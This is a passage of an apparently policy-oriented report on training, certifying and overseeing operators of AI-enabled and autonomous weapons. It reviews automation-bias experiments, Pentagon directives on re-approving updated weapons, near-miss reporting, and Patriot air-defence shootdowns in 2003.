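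NGA does publish a total for its older and broader certification scheme in geospatial intelligence, which has 11 accredited certifications. The agency celebrated its 25,000th certification in March 2025 (NGA, 2025). The total does not show whether certified analysts are better than uncertified ones at rejecting false detections.

The agency's ordinary work offers a more useful precedent. Mark Munsell, then its director of data and digital innovation, told DefenseScoop that it had always been NGA's job to train and qualify people to extract precise coordinates from images, so that guided munitions hit the right place. Those analysts don't fire weapons, but the government requires them to be qualified because a wrong coordinate can kill the wrong people. The same reasoning applies to someone who approves a target that software has proposed.

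### Basic AI courses and the curriculum ordered in June 2026

The Department of Defense wrote its *DoD AI Education Strategy* (2020) because Congress had passed a law requiring a plan for teaching service members in relevant jobs, including a curriculum to give them a basic knowledge of AI.

The Marine Corps made a basic AI course compulsory in May 2026. All active-duty Marines and reservists must finish it by the end of the year, and new Marines within 12 months of their entry-level training. Marines take the course once, and it lasts about 45 minutes, compared with the 200 hours an attack drone operator spends in class. The Corps describes the aim as "awareness rather than technical expertise", according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops* (2026), and was developing intermediate and advanced courses for the next fiscal year. Marines are only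 required to complete the course, and the Corps has announced no measure of its effect on their work.

The curriculum that the White House ordered in June was due on 3 October. It is meant for "relevant personnel" in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The order does not define that term, specify training hours or require an examination.

No finished curriculum appears to be public. On 7 December, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the Pentagon was still creating some "very basic" but compulsory AI training, according to Rebecca Morgan, who directs the academy of its counterintelligence and security agency. It is unclear whether this training is part of the curriculum that the White House ordered, which was due two months earlier.

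Outside audits have not assessed whether training works. In December 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that need AI skills. The department had defined work roles but had made nobody responsible for the remaining steps, which included coding those roles in its personnel systems and developing a qualification programme. All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in September 2025, although GAO considered one partly addressed. The department had planned to finish coding the roles by September 2026 and had warned that it needed more money to carry out the recommendation.

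The audit covered people who do AI work, such as computer scientists, and did not test weapon crews or the staff officers who use targeting software. Its findings still matter for the new curriculum because, until the Pentagon has a reliable list of who needs AI skills, it can count the people who finish a course but cannot calculate what share of those who need the training have had it.

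## Experiments on whether training improves judgement of machine advice

To test whether training improves people's judgement of machine advice, an experimenter has to decide who gets the training, then give trained and untrained people the same advice, some of it wrong. Records of who completed a course do not show whether their judgement improved. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the 1990s, mostly with students at simulated cockpits and control panels. The best-known recent experiment on military trainees provides weaker evidence because it compared two groups that already differed in many ways.

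### Warning people about errors and letting them meet some

Around the end of the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka reported to NASA on students who flew a simulated aircraft. *Automation* describes one experiment in which half of 80 students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid was usually right, and students who had it responded correctly to 89% of events, against 84% for those without it. But on the six occasions when the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed 2.4 events on average, against 0.2 for those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.9 of them on average, although their gauges contradicted the aid and they knew that the gauges were always accurate.

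A second experiment, with 144 students, varied the training. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges, and another that they must. They also told a third group to check, but first taught them that people tend to rely too much on such aids and explained the errors of omission and commission that result. The third group still followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.8 in the first group and 3.3 in the second. The short lesson therefore reduced these errors by about a third relative to the first group, but it did not reduce omissions. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a measurable difference to either kind of error.

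Letting trainees experience a machine's failure can work better than warning them about it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half then trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the rest with one that worked perfectly. When the aid first missed a fault in the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. At the second missed fault the rates were 22% and 18%, so the warned students had apparently learned the same lesson from one real failure. Each group had only about a dozen students, so these percentages are rough, but the first gap is so large that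 it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The benefit was narrow. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at every reading needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory instead included false diagnoses in training. Those trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

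This suggests that if a crew uses software to flag armoured vehicles, practice with false flags will not teach them to look for vehicles the software misses, so instructors would have to include both kinds of error in the training.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with Skitka's result, since a 43% reduction is far from prevention. An official approving a weapon could reasonably expect training to reduce errors of this kind but not to eliminate them.

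### Better judgment or more suspicion

Skitka and Bahner's team counted how often people followed wrong advice. They did not report how often people rejected correct advice, so a course that only made people suspicious of all advice would have looked successful.

Suppose a piece of targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Before a course, operators reject 40 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones. After the course they reject 70 of the wrong ones. What happens to the correct ones depends on what the course changed:

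| | Before the course | After, if only more suspicious | After, if better at telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 | 173 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 855 | 727 | 855 |
| Right decisions in total | 895 | 797 | 925 |

The 173 comes from signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments. It assumes that wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, that both kinds vary along bell curves of the same width, and that an operator rejects everything above some threshold of suspicion. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, measures the operator's skill:

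d′ = z(share of wrong ones rejected) − z(share of correct ones rejected)

Before the course, operators reject 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, is z(0.40) − z(0.05), or −0.25 + 1.64, which is 1.39. Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If operators keep the same skill but lower their threshold for rejection until they reject 70% of the wrong recommendations, they will also reject about 19% of the correct ones.

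The suspicious operators prevent 30 wrong attacks and give up 128 correct ones, a trade that would be hard to defend against incoming missiles.

Sometimes operators should be trained to leave the machine alone. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of the US Navy, which instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches. The flight computer sets the angle of climb, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely.

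### Making people answer for their results

Some evidence suggests that operators may take the same care without a course if they are held accountable for what they approve. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises a flight-simulation experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, in which making participants responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions reduced automation bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, except when the experimenters had made them accountable.

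Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly test scenarios, and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more inclined both to feel responsible and to check. Professional pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so the experimenter's demand may have added little, and the same may be true of soldiers.

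### The nine-country study

These older experiments used cockpits and control panels. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment that gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, half of it wrong, and could keep or change their answer.

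People who knew almost nothing about AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after an AI advised them. The chance was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the overconfidence of people who know only a little.

The curve is weak evidence of what a course would do, because the participants received no training and differed only in what they already knew. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right. The top of the curve is based on few people, as three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are more useful. When they changed their answers because of the algorithm's advice, the change was right about half the time among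 those with little AI background and nearly 70% of the time among those with the most.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, a course director at the US Military Academy at West Point emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course and invited them to do the same aircraft task for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Of these, 236 finished. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues compared those who finished with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

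| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice from either source | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Average AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

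The estimated chances of following wrong advice best summarize the result. They come from a regression on only the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's.

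Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had supposedly had "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. A good course should produce this sensitivity to testing, because a tested adviser usually deserves more trust. The young members of the public did not show it, although the full sample of 9,000 did. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people.

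Kahn and her co-authors suggest that West Point's teaching may explain the difference. The academy says that its teaching moves from basic concepts to applied work, that every cadet learns to use AI tools responsibly, and that students of English or politics learn about military technology along with the engineers. Its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Cadets also go through basic training and take classes such as Introduction to Warfighting. But the paper gives no hours or syllabus for the AI teaching and mentions no practice at catching a machine's errors.

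### Why the comparison cannot credit the training

The cadets applied to West Point and the academy selected them, so assignment was not random. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and those who did may have been more diligent. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets were also more likely to be male (72% against 43%) and to be studying science or engineering (59% against 36%).

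The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT became popular in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and because most people still know little about AI. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker because, by their own theory, a little more knowledge changes how people respond to the advice.

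Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested algorithm, so calling this automation bias is a little harsh. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, but five practice questions measure skill only roughly.

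If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people with more of it should have followed wrong advice less often within each group. The regression found no significant relationship. The nine-country curve does not settle the matter, either. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along it, towards good judgment. The raw averages in the earlier study do peak at a background score of about 0.2, well below the cadets' average, but its fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, almost exactly where the cadets are. (The two studies calculated the scores slightly differently.)

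The finding on algorithm aversion is even weaker. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for cadets, and concludes that training which reduces over-reliance may leave aversion unchanged. It describes these as cases in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which should give about 524 cases whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include every easier round with AI advice. The "aversion" figure therefore seems to include people who had the right answer, received the same answer from the algorithm, and sensibly kept it. It remains unknown whether cadets are any better than the public at accepting good advice.

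West Point could run a much better test cheaply. More than 500 cadets take one compulsory course, so instructors could randomly assign them to take a lesson on machine errors one month or the next, and test everyone between the two lessons.

### Deferring to a machine about whether to kill

Uncertain people can be easy to sway. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilian allies, then showed one image again without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or ally, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

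When a robot disagreed with them, 135 people in a laboratory reversed 58% of their identifications, and 423 people online reversed 67%. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72% to 54% when the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because most of the answers the robot disputed had been right. People who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it.

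Holbrook's participants never learned whether they had been correct, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Bahner's students learned from one failure because they could see it. An officer who approves targets from a headquarters may be more like Holbrook's participants, since news of a mistaken strike can take weeks to arrive or never arrive.

Military trainees can be persuaded to change their moral judgements. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work in a simulated command centre for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of them changed their answers, in almost the same proportion for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting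 civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so these changes are not errors. The experiment also cannot show whether familiarity made the cadets easier to persuade, because all of them had spent the same three months with an adviser.

Professional experience helps more clearly, but it only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

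### From the laboratory to combat

These experiments included some of the pressures of combat. Participants had only seconds to complete the aircraft task, and the students in the cockpit and life-support simulations had several jobs to do at once. Soldiers, too, will probably rely on a machine most when they are unsure and learn to catch mainly the kinds of failure they have met.

Participants were not frightened or exhausted, and no superior officer was demanding an answer. Holbrook's team say their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedure. The West Point experiment also required everyone to answer before seeing the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment designed to test whether answering first makes people less likely to follow a wrong AI assessment. If it does, the cadets might have done worse had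 they seen the machine's flag first.

The machines in these experiments also gave wrong advice far more often than most armies would tolerate. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, as was half of the robot's. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. After months of correct advice, operators may therefore be worse at catching an error than these results suggest.

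The West Point cadets were in their early twenties and had not yet commanded anyone. Kahn and her co-authors want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and the other services. Armies could run these experiments during exercises they already hold. A brigade could randomly assign crews to take a course before or after a field exercise, and testers could plant the same false flags for both groups on the third night, when everyone is tired.

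If the course raised the share of false flags caught from 40% to 70%, the testers would need to plant about 40 false flags in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. For an improvement from 40% to 50%, they would need nearly 400 in each group. They would need more in both cases if each crew saw several of the false flags, because decisions by the same crew may not be independent.

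## Keeping approvals and qualifications valid after fielding

An approval covers a weapon as tested, and an operator's certificate covers the version the operator trained on. Either can go out of date when an army loads new software, gives the weapon a new mission, moves it to different surroundings or adds new kinds of target, or when an enemy changes its countermeasures.

### When a weapon needs another senior review

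The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a new senior review when a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version. The service must then obtain both approvals again.

The directive gives no examples. Suppose officials approved a loitering munition to search open desert for armoured vehicles. A reasonable service might sort later changes like this:

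| What changes | Probably still covered | Probably needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Engineers correct the battery display | Engineers replace the image classifier with a different kind of model |
| Mission | Crews search at a different hour of the day | Crews use the munition to guard a border in peacetime |
| Surroundings | A second desert with similar traffic | Farmland or a town |
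| Targets | The same tanks in new paint | Any lorry that carries a weapon |
| Countermeasures | More of the decoys that testers used | Decoys that the classifier cannot tell from tanks |

Whether the munition needs another review depends largely on how officials worded the first approval. If they approved it for "arid regions", it can move to another desert without another review, but if they named a single valley, the same move might require one. Services therefore have a reason to ask for broad approvals.

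The test also applies only to modified versions. If an army moves an unmodified munition from the desert to farmland, the directive does not clearly require a senior review. Other clauses partly fill this gap by requiring commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, and requiring the service that owns it to watch for new surroundings that call for more tests.

An exempt weapon can also lose its exemption through an update, for example if new software lets a semi-autonomous munition choose its own targets.

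These rules are in some tension with the requirement that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. An army that meets a new decoy on Monday might have the corrected software by Friday but still need two rounds of approval, unless the Deputy Secretary waives them.

The White House order of June 2026 requires a yearly review of the rewritten directive, but not of weapons already in service. No new text has been published, so it is unknown whether the "substantially differ" test will remain.

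### When lawyers must look again

The directive requires a legal review for any "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, with no "substantially" test. Read literally, this requires lawyers to consider every retrained classifier, including those that the senior officials never see. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly advised states to review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed.

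A full review of every update would be excessive, so a lawyer could check only whether the update affects any fact the earlier opinion relied on. Suppose the opinion allowed a munition to be used near villages because the munition ignored tractors in trials. New software for the radio would probably leave the opinion intact, but a retrained classifier would put it in doubt until someone had repeated the tractor trials. The lawyer can check this quickly only if the opinion lists the facts it relied on, so the first review largely determines how fast later ones can be.

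### Retesting and monitoring

The directive requires testers to check that any change made after the first operational tests has not degraded "critical safety features". They must use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states. An operating state is roughly what the weapon is doing at a given moment, such as searching, tracking a vehicle or waiting for the operator.

Each new or revised state needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. For example, an older version of the munition might always wait for its operator after losing the radio link, while an update lets it resume searching immediately. Both states existed before, but the weapon can now search when nobody can stop it.

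Retraining a classifier may change which objects a munition misidentifies as tanks without adding an operating state or a new transition between states. The munition still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order. The general duty to test changes still applies, but a test team that looks mainly at operating states could miss the update's most important effect.

Before fielding, the senior officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and the way crews use it. The military service that owns the weapon does this monitoring, while the Pentagon's operational test office sets standards for collecting the data and directs much of the retesting. According to Military Times, that office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of fast-track programmes. By early 2026, however, it oversaw only a small share of them.

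The directive also gives the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer a monitoring role. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the officer's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. According to GAO, the officer has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering since August 2025. That Under Secretary is one of the three people who approve autonomous weapons before development, so the officer's monitoring could reveal problems with a decision the officer's own superior made.

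EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials on only six of the ten AI projects GAO surveyed had identified operational risks. Monitoring is less useful if nobody has decided which risks to look for.

### One update, step by step

If an enemy starts covering its tanks with heat-blocking nets, engineers might retrain the munition's classifier on pictures of netted tanks and produce version 5.

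Testers first check that the abort command and the limits on time and area still work. They then run versions 4 and 5 on the same 1,000 recordings. Version 4 gets 100 wrong and version 5 gets 70 wrong, so the update cuts errors by 30%. But version 5 corrects 60 of the old errors and makes 30 new ones, which no crew has learned to expect.

Those new errors can outweigh the better score. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that a more accurate version of an AI adviser could make people's decisions worse if its errors no longer matched what they had learned about the old version. The testers should report the 30 new errors separately and look for a pattern, such as whether version 5 mistakes hay trailers under tarpaulins for netted tanks.

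The service next decides whether the senior approval still covers the munition. The targets are the same, but the algorithm and the enemy's countermeasures have changed. If the officials approved the munition partly because it ignored farm vehicles, the trailers are a good reason to consult those officials again. The service can ask the Pentagon's working group for advice, and it needs the lawyers' opinion in any case.

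Crews also need to be told when the software changes. Boeing's MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 Max crashes, shows what can go wrong. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees. During development, engineers extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided what pilots had to learn knew only about the original version. They let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and pilots of older 737s could qualify on the new model without simulator training.

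In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training officials about the change. A jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Other Boeing employees had described the wider version to the FAA officials who judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly, but the officials who set the training did not have that information.

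Boeing made the change before airlines began flying the 737 Max in 2017, so MCAS was not an update to a product already in service. Many pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again two years later, it required pilots to train in a simulator first. Operators of a fielded weapon could easily be left unaware of an update in the same way if engineers tell the testers about it but nobody tells the instructors.

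The notice to crews for version 5 could fit on one page. It should say that the munition now finds netted tanks, that it may attack covered trailers, and that the signs of error crews learned for version 4 may no longer be reliable. Crews then take a short test that includes trailers. Those who fail keep using version 4, so a battalion may use both versions at once, and the screen has to show each crew which one it has.

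The software should log its version number, what it flagged, how the operator responded and how long the response took. In combat, nobody may ever learn whether a particular flag was right, but analysts can still track how often operators reject flags. If the rejection rate jumps from 10% to 25% in the week after an update, either the software has become worse or the crews have misunderstood it. The unit should be able to return to the previous version while someone investigates the cause.

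### Rolling reviews and gradual drift

Retesting can take longer than building the next version. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, argue that reducing bureaucracy cannot remove this problem, because small changes to a model's training can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. They also point out that if reviewers find a defect at the end of development, engineers have to rework every later version built on the defective one.

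One proposal is to run the review alongside development. Armed forces would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, where engineers could consult them before committing to a design. The advisers would probably help most with legal questions and with the evidence reviewers will want. They would help less with testing, since they cannot shorten the time needed for 300 flights. The firm would also choose whether to consult them, so it could avoid raising an awkward problem.

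American regulators already let manufacturers of medical AI submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. Changes that stay within the approved plan need no new application. Senior Pentagon officials could similarly approve a munition together with limits on later versions, such as a maximum rate of misidentifying farm vehicles.

Any approval process that lets small changes through can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose the approved version wrongly attacks 2% of farm vehicles, and each update adds half a percentage point. In 400 trials, testers would expect 8 errors from the approved version and 10 from the next, a difference that chance could easily produce. After ten updates the rate is 7%, or about 28 errors in 400. Testers who compare each version only with the one before it may never find a difference large enough to make them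 stop an update.

Comparing each version with the one officials approved would show the difference clearly. The directive's wording supports this, because it compares a modified weapon with the "previously approved" one. But it does not require anyone to keep the approved version for comparison or to add up the changes. The service that wants the update also makes the initial decision about whether the difference is substantial.

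### The 2026 counter-drone guidance

Hegseth's 28 September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons shows which checks the Pentagon is willing to shorten. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) gives the department's summary of the memo.

| Check | What the memo changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon safety review | The services do not repeat it for the same system, configuration and use | A new review if a material change creates a new risk |
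| Legal review | Lawyers generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and share completed reviews | The requirement for a review |
| Permission to connect to military networks | One department-wide process, taking days or weeks instead of months | Testing and validation beforehand |
| Radio frequencies | Officials look for ways to speed up requests | The need for approval |
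| Rules on operational use | Nothing | Existing policies and law |

Officials may also grant interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent reported in October that the counter-drone task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for these reviews.

Most of this is sensible. The Air Force would learn little by repeating the Army's review of an identical jammer. The rule is harder to apply to software because it depends on what counts as the same "configuration". If a new software version counts as a new configuration, the services cannot skip the review after an update. Otherwise, they must decide whether the update creates a new risk, which they can hardly know for a learned model before testing it.

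The memo also makes refusing a request harder than approving one. An official who refuses must send written reasons to the task force, and if an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. The summary mentions no similar duty to explain an approval. The corrected version of 5 November has officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent. It also drops a line that would have had a particular government lawyer help coordinate fielding reviews, though completed legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's General Counsel.

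### Reporting near misses

When an operator rejects a wrong flag on a school bus, the error provides as much information about the software as an attack on the bus would, but it may not be investigated because nobody was hurt. Suppose the software produces 100 wrong flags in a month and operators reject 95 of them. An army that records only wrong attacks has 5 cases to study instead of 100. If an update then raises the number of wrong flags by 40% and operators catch the same share, wrong attacks rise from 5 to 7, which could be chance, while rejected wrong flags rise from 95 to 133, which probably isn't.

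The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They saved the flight by switching off the motor that was moving the tail. Their written report described faulty instrument readings but did not mention the most alarming symptom or that they had switched off the motor. Mechanics worked on the instruments, and the aircraft took off again the next morning with a crew who did not know what had happened.

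American civil aviation encourages such reports by protecting the people who make them. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports for the FAA, which generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The Pentagon's directive requires data collection and monitoring but contains no equivalent protection for a weapon operator who admits to nearly approving a wrong target. Logs can supply some of the missing information without depending on anyone's honesty, but they cannot show why an operator hesitated.

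### Loss of skill and requalification

Operators can also lose skills even when the software stays the same. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually handled by automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

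*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined a task closer to picking out targets. Doctors in Poland, working without AI, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the aid at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But if the aid caused it, operators who rely on software to find vehicles may also get worse at finding them on their own, which they must do when jamming cuts the software off. Regular practice without the software would help maintain the skill and show how much of it remains.

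The armed forces require regular requalification for older skills. Most Marines requalify with their rifles every year, and Navy pilots fly a yearly check with an evaluator. For autonomous weapons, the directive tells the services to review training courses "periodically", but it sets no deadline for operators to requalify and does not expressly require a new certificate after an update. It is also hard to establish how often drone crews requalify in practice, partly because the Marine Corps, for one, does not track its crews' flight hours centrally.

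A yearly operator test would suit a rifle better than a munition with a classifier, because the classifier can change between tests. If engineers update it every six weeks, an operator who passed in January could be using the third new version by June with a certificate that still looks valid.

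## What air-defence accidents show about review and training

Air defence has the longest record of trained crews operating highly automated weapons. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis combat system entered service in the 1980s after years of testing. Both can fire without a person approving each shot, and both have been used in several wars. Their crews have shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner, and official investigators have examined what the systems displayed, what the crews did and how they had trained.

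Both systems mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, so their accidents are poor evidence of how often a learned image classifier will be wrong. They are better evidence of how crews treat a machine that is usually right and of whether a service acts on known faults. The accidents don't show whether the Pentagon's senior review works, because both systems were in service long before it existed.

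### How Patriot came to run automatically

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's software identifies and ranks threats, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at any target that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, took part in early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because its rules handled unusual cases poorly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

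Crews abandoned this sensible restriction in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

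The training suited that default, and the Army's board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Courses aimed to certify crews quickly so they could join their unit's rotation, and completing the drills became the measure of readiness. Certified operators had therefore shown that they could carry out the firing procedure, but not that they could tell when the software was wrong.

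### The two shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado on 22 March 2003 did not have its communications equipment, which was still in transit from the United States. Brookings, drawing on the British inquiry, reports that the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The battery never detected the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which should have marked it as friendly, either because the aircraft's transponder failed or because the battery could not receive the signal.

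Patriot's rules classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew had permission to fire in self-defence and did so.

Kahn and her colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Such confirmation adds little safety if the operator has only the information on the screen and has learned to trust it.

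Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people time to check again.

In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died.

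Brookings gives a different version, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approved the software's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. In both versions, nobody checked the track in time. Hawley's version suggests that officers needed to know what the order "ready" would do in each mode, while the other suggests that the operator needed practice at rejecting a recommendation. In Hawley's version, the safeguard introduced after one accident also helped to cause the next, because commanders had changed the procedure without making sure that everyone understood it.

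The Army's board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, intercepting eight and probably the ninth. Patriot also killed three friendly airmen in the same few weeks, and a test that scored only missile interceptions would not have counted those deaths.

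Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Suppose that the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat. This rate of 0.01% is an assumption, because the board published no false-alarm rate. The expected number of false targets is then:

41,000 × 0.0001 = 4.1

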